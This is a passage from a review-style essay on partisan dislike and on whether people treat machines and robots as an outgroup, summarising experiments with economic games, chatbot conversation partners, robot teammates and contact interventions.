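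Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023) replied in *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?* that the same results could come from people who care only about policy. Someone who learns that a stranger holds a typically Republican view can guess what else that stranger believes. Dias and Lelkes had tested whether such guesses explained the effect of disloyal views, and found that they did not. Orr and her colleagues argued that it is very hard to change what people believe about a person's party without also changing what they believe about that person's policies. When the researchers made party loyalty and policy conflict, participants cared much more about policy.

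The choice of issues might also bias the result. Anderson's poster *Policy, Not Partisanship, Drives Affective Polarization* addresses this by drawing 50 policies from a list of 261 and showing them to 2,822 people. It concludes that policy, rather than partisanship, drives people's dislike of the other side.

Policy disagreement clearly causes a fair amount of partisan dislike. How much the party label adds is uncertain, because half of its effect disappears once people know one of a person's opinions, and the other half may reflect guesses about that person's other opinions. Parties therefore differ from minimal groups, where people can't infer from a label what anyone wants to do to them.

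### Loyal supporters who do not hate the other side

Party identity alone does not seem enough to produce hostility, because the most loyal supporters are not reliably the most hostile. Bankert and Zingher found that strength of party support correlated only weakly with dislike of the other party (0.11 to 0.15, depending on the measure of dislike), accounting for at most about 2 per cent of the variation. They also used a scale that measures identity more directly, for instance by asking whether criticism of the party feels like a personal insult. Its correlation with coldness towards the other party was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Careless answers partly explain this low figure, since it rose to 0.17 among people who took more time over the survey.

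People who merely leaned towards a party rated the other party more coldly than weak supporters did. Leaners gave it 24 degrees on average, weak supporters gave it 32, and strong supporters gave it 20. Bankert and Zingher suggest that leaners may define themselves partly by the party they dislike, though their data cannot confirm this.

The American National Election Study shows a somewhat stronger link between loyalty and dislike, and the correlation grew from 0.14 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2024. Mason's theory would predict this growth if party identity has come to overlap more with other identities. But even at 0.31, loyalty explains only about a tenth of the variation in dislike.

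Bankert and Zingher also looked for traits that distinguish strong supporters who loathe the other party from those who do not. Strong supporters who called themselves extremely liberal or conservative rated the other party about 12 points colder than moderates. Strong views on abortion or government services predicted a difference of 4 to 6 points. Those who went to religious services more than once a week were about 16 points warmer towards the other party than those who never went. Two people can therefore be equally attached to a party and feel very differently about its opponents. These findings are correlations, so they do not show that ideology makes people hostile or that religion restrains them.

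Political campaigns may also turn loyalty into dislike. Iyengar and colleagues followed a group of voters through the 2008 presidential campaign and found that the gap in their feelings about the parties widened. The effect was about twice as large in battleground states, where campaigning is heaviest. In 2004, the gap was wider in states where candidates ran more attack advertisements. These effects were small and are hard to interpret, because campaigns remind people of their party identity but also repeatedly tell them that the other side is dangerous. Either the reminder or the message could be responsible. However, the Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report* found no change in affective polarization from before that year's vote to after it.

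### Can a conversation reduce the dislike?

If people dislike political opponents partly because they expect them to disagree, meeting an opponent who agrees should reduce that dislike. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,983 American adults and a chatbot running on the language model GPT-4.1. Each participant chose a political issue and wrote down a position on it. The chatbot then played a Democrat or a Republican and agreed or disagreed with that position in a conversation of up to four exchanges. A chatbot suits this kind of experiment because researchers can change its party without changing its opinions, which they can't do with a real person.

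Before talking to a chatbot, participants rated their own party 47.5 degrees warmer than the other on average, a gap that measures affective polarization. Kim and colleagues compared each group with the participants who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. Talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed the gap by 5.3 degrees, mainly because participants felt 4.3 degrees warmer towards that party. Talking to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party narrowed it by 3.1 degrees, mainly because participants felt 2.3 degrees colder towards their own party. They did not feel noticeably warmer towards the other party.

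An opponent who disagreed also seemed to narrow the gap, by 3 points, but that effect disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. None of the conversations changed people's views on the issue.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again in what looked like an unrelated survey. Their feelings about the parties no longer differed according to which chatbot they had talked to. The only lasting effect was that people who had talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them thought the party's members were further from their own position. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effects of repeated conversations might last longer, but people may not want them, since participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion.

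### Does the dislike harm democracy?

Iyengar and colleagues worried that people who think their opponents are dishonest or stupid will not accept laws those opponents pass. They noted that Americans whose party was out of power had become much less satisfied with democracy since 2000. However, losing elections could make people unhappy with both the other party and democracy, without either feeling causing the other.

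A better test is to change how people feel about the other party and see whether their attitudes to democracy change too. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood reported in 2023 that affective polarization had little influence on support for democratic norms or for cooperation between the parties. Jan Voelkel and colleagues likewise found that interventions that reduced partisan dislike did not reliably reduce anti-democratic attitudes. A voter's feelings about opponents need not determine whether he accepts their victories or excuses his own party's leader for breaking the rules.

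These experiments don't show that the dislike is harmless. We may learn little about the effects of decades of growing contempt from a brief and fairly small change in feeling. The thermometer may also miss the feelings that matter most. *Beyond Valence* argues that some studies may have found no political effects because they ignored how intense people's emotions were. Anger can drive people to protest, whereas sadness may make them give up on politics, but someone feeling either could rate the other party at 20 degrees.

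The danger may also come mainly from a minority. Bankert and Zingher describe a 2021 study by Martherus and colleagues on dehumanization, or seeing political opponents as less than fully human. Dehumanization was only weakly related to how strongly people supported their own party, and it rose sharply only among those who disliked the other party most. An average rating for a whole country would hardly reflect such a group. Bankert and Zingher point out that nobody has established how much dislike a democracy can withstand, and they want researchers to compare people's ratings with their behavior, such as intimidating voters or refusing to accept an election result.

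## Do people treat machines as an outgroup by default?

People often cooperate less with a partner when they believe it is a machine. Researchers call this the machine penalty, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes it as a recurrent finding. One explanation is that people see humans as their ingroup and machines as an outgroup. But people may also assume that a machine has no feelings to hurt or no use for money. Anyone who acts on those assumptions will treat machines worse than humans, even without thinking of humanity as a group.

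Most of the evidence comes from games that people play for real money, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by being selfish, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they are both selfish. In the trust game, the first player takes a risk to create a gain, and the second decides whether to share it. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so keeping everything cannot be a precaution against a selfish partner.

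### Does the label alone reduce cooperation?

De Melo, Terada and Santos (2019) tested the outgroup explanation in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*. They had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma online. If both players cooperated, each got 5 points, and if neither did, each got 4. If only one cooperated, that player got 2 and the other got 7. Each point became a ticket in a lottery for about $30.

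The researchers told each participant that their partner was either another participant or an autonomous machine. Every partner was actually a script that acted selfishly in the first round and then copied the participant's previous choice. Because the supposed humans and machines played the same way, any difference in cooperation had to come from what participants believed about their partners.

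Each partner also had a virtual face typical of either the United States or Japan. Some faces showed cooperative emotions, such as joy when both players cooperated and regret when the partner took advantage of the participant. Others showed competitive emotions, such as joy when the partner did so, and the rest stayed neutral.

When the face came from the other culture, participants cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds with supposed humans and 34 per cent with machines (p = 0.042, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 per cent of the time). The gap was not significant when the face showed cooperative emotions. When the face came from the participant's own culture, there was no gap. De Melo and his colleagues concluded that people treat machines as an outgroup by default, but that a shared culture or a friendly expression can override this.

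The evidence that culture matters is weaker than it looks. De Melo and colleagues analysed the same-culture and other-culture pairings separately, and never tested whether the gap in cooperation between humans and machines was significantly larger in one than in the other. The gap just reached significance in one half of the data and was absent from the other, which does not establish that culture made the difference. They also found that, when no emotion was shown, participants tended to cooperate more with humans from the other culture than with humans from their own, and suggest that people may overcompensate to avoid seeming prejudiced. If so, some of the gap came from extra courtesy towards foreigners rather than coldness towards machines.

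In the other-culture pairings, participants cooperated in 45 per cent of rounds with partners that showed cooperative emotions and 29 per cent with partners that showed competitive ones. This difference was more than twice as large as the difference between partners labelled as humans and those labelled as machines.

De Melo first proposed the outgroup explanation with Carnevale and Gratch in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers* (2014). In the paper's first experiment, 47 people played a dictator game with 20 lottery tickets. They gave 33 per cent of their tickets to supposed humans and 15 per cent to computers. However, the researchers had told them that nobody would get the prize if a computer won, so a ticket given to a computer was wasted.

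A second experiment, with 184 people, gave the recipients faces of the same ethnicity as the participant or a different one. Participants gave 21 per cent of their tickets to supposed humans and 15 per cent to computers. They gave 23 per cent to recipients of their own ethnicity and 13 per cent to others, a difference of 10 percentage points, compared with 6 between humans and computers. A face of the participant's own ethnicity raised offers to humans and computers by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. In the 2019 paper, the gap disappeared when the face looked familiar, so the two papers' results conflict on whether a shared ethnicity makes up for being a machine.

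Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others that separated the effect of a partner's behavior from the effect of what participants believed the partner was. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot, and the researchers sometimes lied about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with bots. The label can therefore reduce cooperation even with a machine that plays well, although we can't tell from this result what the label means to people.

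### Is disagreement worse from a machine?

Another test for an outgroup effect is whether people are quicker to penalise a machine than a human for the same thing. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (2025), Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues expected them to be. They adapted Deschrijver and Ramsey's experiments, in which people divided money without being put into groups.

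Each of the 500 participants judged whether a cloud of dots contained more or fewer than a given number. The researchers paired each participant with a fictitious earlier player, described to about half of them as a human and to the rest as an AI agent. Participants then decided how many points this player should get if its answer had matched theirs, and how many if it had not.

Participants favoured a player who agreed with them, and did so equally for humans and AI agents. Pull scores, which run from −12 to 12, differed by 0.05 between the human and AI conditions (95 per cent interval −0.52 to 0.61). Neither trust in AI nor general liking for it predicted how strongly participants penalised disagreement.

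This does not rule out a preference for humans, because no participant chose between a human and an AI. Each dealt with a single recipient, and the scores compare how much that recipient would get if it agreed and if it disagreed. Someone who was generous to humans and stingy to AI agents could get the same score in either condition. The researchers were also vague about what an AI agent would do with money, and 32 participants doubted the story or suspected that the other player did not exist. Excluding these participants did not significantly change the scores.

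People may also divide AI systems into an ingroup and an outgroup. Sun, Xu and Xu (2024), in *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, ran trust games with 160 people in a Chinese laboratory and another 160 people online in the United States. In both experiments, participants trusted ingroup agents more than outgroup agents, and they trusted agents more if they were humanlike. Every agent was an AI, so the experiments could not show whether people would trust an outgroup human more than an ingroup machine. The results do suggest that even when people know an agent is a machine, that may not be the category that matters most to them.

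### Why people exploit a machine they trust

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, as they often seem to expect of human outgroups. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea by asking people what they would do and what they thought their partner would do. Each person played once, with a human or an AI that the researchers had built to choose as humans do.

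They used four well-known games. Chicken is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players do worst when both are selfish. In the stag hunt, each player earns 100 points if both cooperate. A player who cooperates alone gets nothing, and a player who doesn't cooperate always gets 50.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected the human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
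|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected AI partners to cooperate about as often as human partners, with no significant differences, but they took advantage of AI partners more. The largest gap was among second players in the trust game, who knew that their partner had already cooperated. Three quarters of them shared the gain with a human, but only a third shared it with an AI.

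In the stag hunt, people could beat a cooperative partner only by giving up 50 points of their own. People who saw machines as a rival group might have done this, just as Tajfel's boys often gave up gains for a lead. Few participants did, although they took advantage of machines when doing so earned them more. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 98 per cent cooperated with a human and 91 per cent with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attributed this small difference to participants being less sure of what the AI would do.

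A further game tested how people would respond to pure kindness. In its second move, the partner could take a risk that only helped the participant, who then chose whether to share four stars equally or take them all. Of the participants who faced this choice, 43 per cent shared with a human partner and 22 per cent shared with an AI. Those who took everything from the AI felt much less guilty than those who took everything from a human. Only about 50 people in each condition reached this choice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

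Karpus and his colleagues rejected the outgroup explanation because their participants did not distrust the AI. They cited a meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, which linked weaker cooperation with outgroups to lower expectations of them. This is a good argument against an outgroup bias based on low expectations, but people may still be more generous to their own group even when they expect outsiders to behave well. The same meta-analysis found some favouritism even in dictator games, where such expectations don't matter.

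A later experiment found the same pattern of motives but little difference in overall cooperation. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in Britain play prisoner's dilemmas with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. Participants cooperated with humans 50.7 per cent of the time and with AI partners 47.8 per cent of the time, not a significant difference. When they chose not to cooperate with an AI, they had expected it to cooperate 41 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when they chose not to cooperate with a human.

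The partner's gender made far more difference than whether the partner was human or AI. People cooperated 59 per cent of the time with female partners and 40 per cent with male ones, and they cooperated more with female partners among both humans and AI systems. Male participants cooperated somewhat less with AI partners than with humans (43 against 48 per cent), while women cooperated almost equally with both. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the penalty against AI partners shrank because a gender made them seem more human, but the study had no AI partners without a gender label for comparison. A label as familiar as gender may also have drawn attention away from whether the partner was human, as self-categorization theory would predict.

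### Who gets the machine's money?

A person deciding whether to share money with a machine may wonder who benefits. If nobody does, keeping the money harms no one, and sharing it is pointless rather than generous. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine partners and found that 132 did not mention what happened to the machine's earnings.

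They then varied this in an experiment with 1,198 people. The 899 who made decisions each chose 30 times between two ways of splitting money, one better for themselves and one better for the partner. Some played a dictator game, and others responded to a partner that had moved first. The table combines both games.

| Partner and who received its earnings | Rate of sharing |
|---|---|
| Human, who kept them | 29.9% |
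| Machine, another participant received them | 24.3% |
| Machine, its programmer received them | 23.5% |
| Machine, no information given | 14.5% |
| Machine, which kept them | 13.4% |
| Machine, nobody received them | 9.4% |

People shared about 21 percentage points less with a machine than with a human when nobody received the machine's earnings. When another participant received them, the gap was less than 6 points, or about a quarter as large. The remaining gap might be a bias against machines, but von Schenk and colleagues suggest it could instead arise because any go-between makes the person who finally gets the money seem more distant.

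The researchers also estimated how much money participants would give up to help their partner. A participant who was already ahead would give up about 53 pence to get another human one more pound, and about 31 pence if the pound went to a human through a machine. If no human benefited, the amount was close to zero. Participants disliked being behind a human about as much as being behind a machine.

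People who knew nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings were about as selfish as those who knew the machine kept them. When von Schenk and her colleagues later asked those uninformed players where the money went, 42 per cent said nobody got it. Only 18 per cent said so among 150 other people who read the same instructions but had not played, and so had no selfish choices to justify. Some players apparently came to believe that nobody got the money because this made their selfishness harmless. Similar ignorance is common outside the laboratory, since few people who haggle with a company's chatbot know exactly who gains if they lose.

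The researchers sorted participants into types by their choices, and called one type "spiteful" because it preferred to be ahead and to keep the partner behind. This type made up 11 per cent of participants with human partners and 55 per cent of those with machine partners whose earnings went to nobody. The difference could be read as hostility, but few participants in the second case gave up any of their own money to reduce the machine's. When taking an extra pound from a machine hurts no one, a person who takes it every time will be classed as spiteful whether or not she wishes the machine ill.

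The payoffs do not fully explain why people treat machines differently. Karpus and his colleagues repeated their trust game with an AI that earned money for an institution, and second players still exploited it. But an institution is harder to sympathise with than another participant. Neither experiment used a machine that earned money for someone participants cared about, such as a friend or a charity they support, which would better test whether they mind the machine itself.

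### Less mind or less "us"?

People may feel they owe a machine less because they think it has less of a mind, even if they know that somebody will benefit. De Melo's 2014 paper treats this belief as part of the outgroup explanation. The paper distinguishes agency, the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to sense and feel, and argues that people exclude computers from the human group because computers seem to have less of both. On this account, people first see the machine as having less of a mind, then place it outside the group, and then favour the group's members.

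People may not need to see machines as an outgroup to feel less guilty about exploiting them. Believing that a machine cannot suffer is reason enough. Brain-imaging studies that de Melo and colleagues reviewed in 2019 fit this simpler account, because they seem to show indifference to machines more than dislike. When people played rock-paper-scissors, a brain region that helps them work out what others are thinking became more active against a human, but not against a machine that followed a known rule. People also showed a weaker response, in a region associated with negative emotions, to an unfair offer from a machine than to the same offer from a person.

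Karpus and colleagues suggest a related reason. People feel obliged to reciprocate when another person chooses to give something up for a shared benefit. A machine that cooperates may seem to be only following its program, and so to have made no sacrifice that needs to be reciprocated. Participants' explanations of their own choices are consistent with this. Those who cooperated with an AI were more likely to mention their own interests, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to mention mutual benefit.

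To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would need to change how much mind a machine seems to have without changing its group, or the other way round. The cooperative faces in de Melo's 2019 experiment do not do this, because a machine that seems to regret exploiting someone looks both friendlier and more capable of feeling. The faces from different cultures come closer, because a Japanese face does not suggest more of a mind than an American one. If a familiar face closed the gap in how people treat humans and machines, group membership would be the better explanation. The researchers did not test that comparison directly, and the 2014 and 2019 papers disagree on it.

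### Partners that can talk

Many of these results predate the widespread use of language models. The partners in the main experiments were scripts, programs that imitated human choices, or players that did not exist, and none of them could hold a conversation. People now negotiate with language models and ask them for advice, so they may bring different expectations to a game.

People still seem to treat a language model worse than a human when it cannot talk during the game. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes a study by Dvorak and colleagues in which people were less trusting, cooperative and fair when they knew that the other player was GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. It also describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which people exchanged messages with a language model before each prisoner's dilemma. Both sides cooperated at high rates when the researchers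 had instructed the model to care about fairness, rather than to be cooperative or selfish.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested the effect of conversation more directly. Between March and June 2026, 234 people at two British laboratories played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most knew they were playing a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some could not talk to it, some could chat once before each game, and others before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round.

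In a study by Anwar and Georgalos, people cooperated with a chatbot in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not talk to it. One chat raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. People cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner they could also chat with than with the chatbot, although the difference was no longer significant in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that once people could talk to their partner, they did not cooperate less with a machine than with a human.

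The results cannot show whether conversation removed a penalty, because nobody in the experiment played with a human without talking. The chatbot was also unusually cooperative. It opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten, and when cooperation broke down in the games without chat, the human had been selfish first 99.6 per cent of the time. The supposed humans and machines in de Melo's 2019 experiment played identically, but here the two kinds of partner behaved differently, so people may have responded to the chatbot's conduct and long messages rather than to the fact that it was a machine. The chatbot games with conversation took place in Lancaster and the human ones in Birmingham, though the instructions were the same.

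Still, 40 per cent of participants who could not talk to the chatbot seem to have played selfishly throughout, even though it almost always began by cooperating. Among those who could talk to it, almost none seem to have played this way, and those who promised to cooperate nearly always did. These results are easier to explain if people don't know what a machine will do, or don't feel bound to it until they have made it a promise, than if they arrive with a settled dislike of machines.

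People also cooperated differently depending on the partner. With a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which means meeting selfishness with selfishness and cooperation with cooperation. With the chatbot and the same chances to talk, hardly anyone seemed to play that way, and the most common strategy was to cooperate regardless of what the partner did. Anwar and Georgalos warn that the two strategies are difficult to tell apart when a partner is rarely selfish, as the chatbot was. But von Schenk and her colleagues found something similar in a different setting. When no human benefited from a machine's earnings, participants treated the machine much the same whether it had been kind or unkind to them. People seem to reciprocate less with machines than with each other, which makes them less likely to return a machine's favours but also less likely to hold a grudge against it.

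## Will people side with a machine teammate against a human?

A person who plays a trust game with a machine usually has no other tie to it. In an office or an online game, however, she may have a machine as a teammate and a human as an opponent. If people see machines as an outgroup above all else, she should favour the human, but if they go by whichever membership is salient at the time, species or team, as self-categorization theory implies, she may well favour the machine.

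### Who gets the loudest noise?

Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, tested this with 81 American students. They came to the laboratory four at a time and joined two teams, each with two humans and two robots. The teams competed to guess the prices of things such as couches and watches. After each round, one member of the winning team assigned a blast of noise to each of the eight players.

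The experimenters told participants that the blasts ranged from 80 decibels, like someone practising the piano, to 135, like a live rock band, and that 120 was the threshold of pain. No two players could get the same level, so participants had to rank the players. But there were twelve levels, 5 decibels apart, so a participant could have kept everyone below the pain threshold. The experimenters also said that the robots heard much as humans do and found the noise about as unpleasant. In reality, each participant played alone with a simulation and heard nothing above 100 decibels.

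Participants gave softer blasts to their own team than to the other team, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. When these preferences conflicted, participants favored their team, giving robot teammates softer blasts than human opponents.

Fraune measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in a measure that one factor explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain.

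| Measure | Own team or other team | Human or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of noise | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Feeling part of a group with the player | 0.397 | 0.145 |
| Liking | 0.180 | 0.118 |
| Positive emotions, such as respect | 0.036 (not significant) | 0.167 |
| Player's perceived ability to feel | 0.000 | 0.438 |

Team mattered much more than species when participants assigned noise, but not when they reported their emotions. They liked robot teammates and human opponents about equally (5.64 and 5.57 on a 7-point scale). They thought humans were much more able to feel than robots, whichever team the humans were on. Fraune writes that participants rated robot teammates above human opponents on the ability to feel, but the ratings show the reverse (3.67 against 5.46). People could therefore spare a robot the noise at a human's expense while still believing that the human was more able to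 feel.

Participants may have given opponents louder blasts without being hostile to them, because each quiet blast given to a teammate left one fewer for everyone else. A rating of 5.57 is also well on the "like" side of the scale. Participants who felt closer to their teammates gave them softer blasts, while their opinions of opponents did not predict how much noise the opponents got. Fraune interpreted this as a sign that closeness to their own team, rather than dislike of the other, motivated people. Participants may also have hoped that teammates would spare them in return, as bounded generalized reciprocity predicts.

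The robots' appearance made less difference than Fraune expected. For 45 participants, the robots were humanoids that greeted them in English, and for the other 36 they were wheeled discs that had the body of a robot vacuum cleaner and only beeped. When assigning noise, participants distinguished less between humans and humanoids than between humans and discs, but they favoured robot teammates over human opponents to a similar degree with both kinds of robot. Participants liked humanoid teammates slightly more than human opponents (5.86 against 5.49) and disc-shaped teammates slightly less (5.34 against 5.68), a pattern that only just reached statistical significance.

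The mix of humans and robots on a team does not seem to matter much either. An earlier experiment with 102 people varied whether humans were a minority, half or a majority of the participant's own team. In all three cases, people treated robot teammates better than human opponents. They also distinguished more between humans and robots on their own team than on the opposing team.

In *Ties That Bind* (2024), Collins, Fraune and colleagues repeated the noise experiment in Japan and compared the results with American ones. Japanese participants also favoured both human and robot teammates over opponents, and they treated robots more positively than Americans did.

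### Pleasure at an opponent's loss

Schadenfreude, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune, is closer to hostility than favouritism is. De Jong, Hortensius and colleagues looked for it in online games with people in Britain (*Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, 2021). They told each participant that the other players were one human and two robots, though all three were computer programs. Pairs competed to react fastest when a square changed colour. The faster pair gained five points and the slower pair lost two. Participants teamed up with each of the other players in turn, for ten rounds each.

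After every round, participants rated on scales from 0 to 1 how good and how bad each player's result made them feel. The table shows how much better they felt about another player's loss than about their own. One experiment used Cozmo, a small toy-like robot, and the other used Nao, the humanoid that Fraune had used.

| Who lost | Cozmo (87 people) | Nao (93 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Human teammate | 0.04 | 0.01 |
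| Robot teammate | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Human opponent | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Robot opponent | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Moving a player from one team to the other changed these ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4, while replacing a human with a robot changed them by at most 0.05. Empathy followed the same pattern. In the Cozmo experiment, participants felt as good about a robot teammate's win as about their own, but 0.38 less good about an opponent's win, whether the opponent was human or robot.

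These feelings are hard to separate from the wish to win. One pair won whenever the other lost, so a participant who felt good when an opponent lost may just have been pleased with the five points. Participants who identified more with their team took more pleasure in the other team's losses, which fits social identity theory, but they may also have cared more about winning. Teammates in the reaction game always won or lost together, whereas Fraune's participants could treat two teammates differently. This could explain why Fraune found a clear preference for human teammates over robot ones and de Jong and colleagues did not.

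### A teammate or a tool?

Fraune's robots wore the same coloured armbands as their human teammates, which gave the humans and robots on each team a common ingroup identity. Without such a cue, people may not see a robot as part of their group. *Scammed by robots* (2025) describes research in which several people interacted with a single robot, and often saw it as an outsider and cooperated with it less.

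People also don't necessarily see a machine on their team as an equal. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people who played cooperation games in a group with an AI afterwards described it as fair, trustworthy and part of the team, but more as a tool than a teammate. Most would not have blamed it if the group had failed.

People can also be harder on a machine because it belongs to their own group. Psychologists use the term "black sheep effect" for people's tendency to judge misbehaving members of their own group more severely than misbehaving outsiders. *The black sheep effect*, an experiment with 72 people, found that participants viewed a disagreeable robot from their own group less favourably than one from the other group.

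### Does contact improve attitudes to machines?

Working with one robot might also change how people feel about robots in general. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that members of different groups become less prejudiced when they meet under good conditions, an idea known as the contact hypothesis. The most important of these conditions are equal status, shared goals, cooperation and support from authorities.

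Among humans, there is fairly strong evidence that contact between groups reduces prejudice. A 2006 meta-analysis by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp supported this hypothesis. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a 2019 review by Paluck and colleagues, which found that contact typically reduces prejudice. Tolerant people may seek out more contact, which could explain a correlation, but experiments and studies that follow people over time also support the hypothesis. Contact seems to work mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and friendship works better than a superficial meeting. However, bad experiences increase prejudice, and groups often keep apart outside the laboratory.

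In an early test with robots, *Would You Like to Play with Me?*, Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André (2014) had 38 Germans play a card game with two humanoid robots of the same model. One robot had a German name, Maik, a German flag, and had supposedly been programmed by German students. The other had an Arab name, Malik, an Egyptian flag, and had supposedly been programmed by Egyptians. Half the participants had Maik as a partner and Malik as a rival, and the other half had the reverse. No other human played, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would side with a robot against a person.

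Each participant had seven points to divide between the robots. Those partnered with Maik gave it an average of 1.71 more points than Malik, while those partnered with Malik gave it 0.90 more than Maik. Since seven points cannot be split evenly, the smallest possible lead was one point. On average, participants favored their assigned partner whatever its nationality, but they exceeded this minimum only for Maik, the German robot. A machine's nationality can evidently affect how people treat it, as de Melo's results with same-culture faces also suggested.

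Under the contact hypothesis, working with Malik should have improved people's opinion of it. But participants considered it no more competent or capable of thought and feeling as a partner than as a rival. They felt slightly closer to it as a partner (3.23 against 2.87 on a 7-point scale), but the difference was far from statistically significant. With so few participants, Häring and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also compared cooperation with competition, so there was no group without contact with Malik.

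Two Turkish experiments published in 2026 did include people who had no contact. They adapted the "fast friendship" procedure, in which strangers from different groups take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The participant's partner was a humanoid robot called Doğa. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot, which gave prepared answers.

In the first experiment, with 103 students, those who talked to Doğa felt warmer towards social robots than those who had not met it (p = 0.019). The second experiment, with 148 members of the public, added a third group who spent a couple of minutes in a room with the silent robot. Warmth did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.16), but people who had talked to Doğa trusted robots more and felt more sympathy for them than either of the other groups. The researchers argue that these feelings improved attitudes indirectly,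 because people with more sympathy for robots also felt warmer towards them. This is weaker evidence than a difference in warmth between the groups would have been.

Talking to Doğa did not significantly change people's warmth towards industrial robots or robots in general in either experiment, and it did not make them less anxious about robots. People may have seen one friendly robot as too unusual to judge other robots by. Neither experiment included a conversation without personal questions, which might have increased trust and sympathy just as much.

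Other recent experiments use AI systems as stand-ins for human groups. Voronin (2026), in *Computers Are Soci(Et)Al Actors*, had 229 British Instagram users interact with AI-generated profiles. When the profiles showed signs of a transgender identity, users became less anxious about transgender people and more empathetic towards them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) uses a chatbot to present the views of the other political party, much as Kim and colleagues did. These experiments concern people's feelings towards the humans an AI represents, and someone could feel more kindly towards political opponents without thinking any better of chatbots.

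### Low stakes and unfamiliar robots

Fraune's participants lost nothing by siding with a robot, and they believed their human opponents would hear a moment of louder noise as a result. People may be less loyal to a machine teammate when a human opponent could lose a job, or when the machine might later take their own. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) notes that fear of replacement could affect how workers react to robots, and that a robot colleague could change how they identify with their team. A half-hour game cannot show how a working relationship with a robot develops.

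The robots were also unfamiliar. Fewer than one in ten participants in either Turkish experiment had dealt with a robot before, and de Jong's participants saw theirs only in a short video. People who use a language model every day already have an opinion of it, so an armband or a team logo may do less to change how they see it.

The most important point for predicting political conflict is that the teams usually mixed humans and machines. Each of Fraune's teams contained both humans and robots, so participants could not support their own team by opposing machines in general. If humans and AI systems became rival blocs, the humans would be on one side and the machines on the other. De Jong's game had this arrangement in a third of its rounds, when the participant and the other human faced two robots, but the published averages combine those rounds with the rest.

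In January, Chen, Shan and Yang (2026) registered an experiment that would add real money, *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*. They plan to have 600 people act as employers and divide tasks between two workers. The first worker is always a human from the employer's own group. The second is another human from that group, a human from the other group, or an AI from either group. The groups are Democrats and Republicans in one half of the study, and admirers of Klee and of Kandinsky in the other. Each AI model is assigned to a group by its political leaning or its stated taste in paintings.

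Employers would make 22 decisions about each pair of workers, with different earnings per task each time. Chen and colleagues could then estimate how much money people give up to avoid an AI, and whether they give up less when it belongs to their own group. The registration lists the trial as in development and gives no results. No employer would choose directly between an AI from her own group and a human from the other, so the researchers would have to infer which she prefers by comparing her separate choices.

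## What lies behind bias against AI?

An employer who gives up money to avoid hiring an AI could be trying to protect human jobs. She might also find it unsettling that a machine can do human work, or think that machines don't matter morally. Only some of these motives resemble prejudice between human groups.

Intergroup threat theory, which grew out of work by the psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan in the 1980s, explains prejudice as a response to threats that people think an outgroup poses. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to a group's jobs, resources, safety or power, as when residents expect immigrants to lower their wages. An identity threat, which the theory calls symbolic, is a perceived danger to what makes the group distinct or valued, such as its local customs. Either can make people dislike an outgroup, even if the danger is imaginary.

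In Brewer's account, perceived threat is the main thing that turns favouritism into hostility, so it matters whether people feel threatened by AI. A perceived threat to human identity is a better sign than a perceived threat to jobs that people are thinking as humans against machines, because a worker can oppose robots that might take her job without seeing humanity as a group.

### Robots that outperform people

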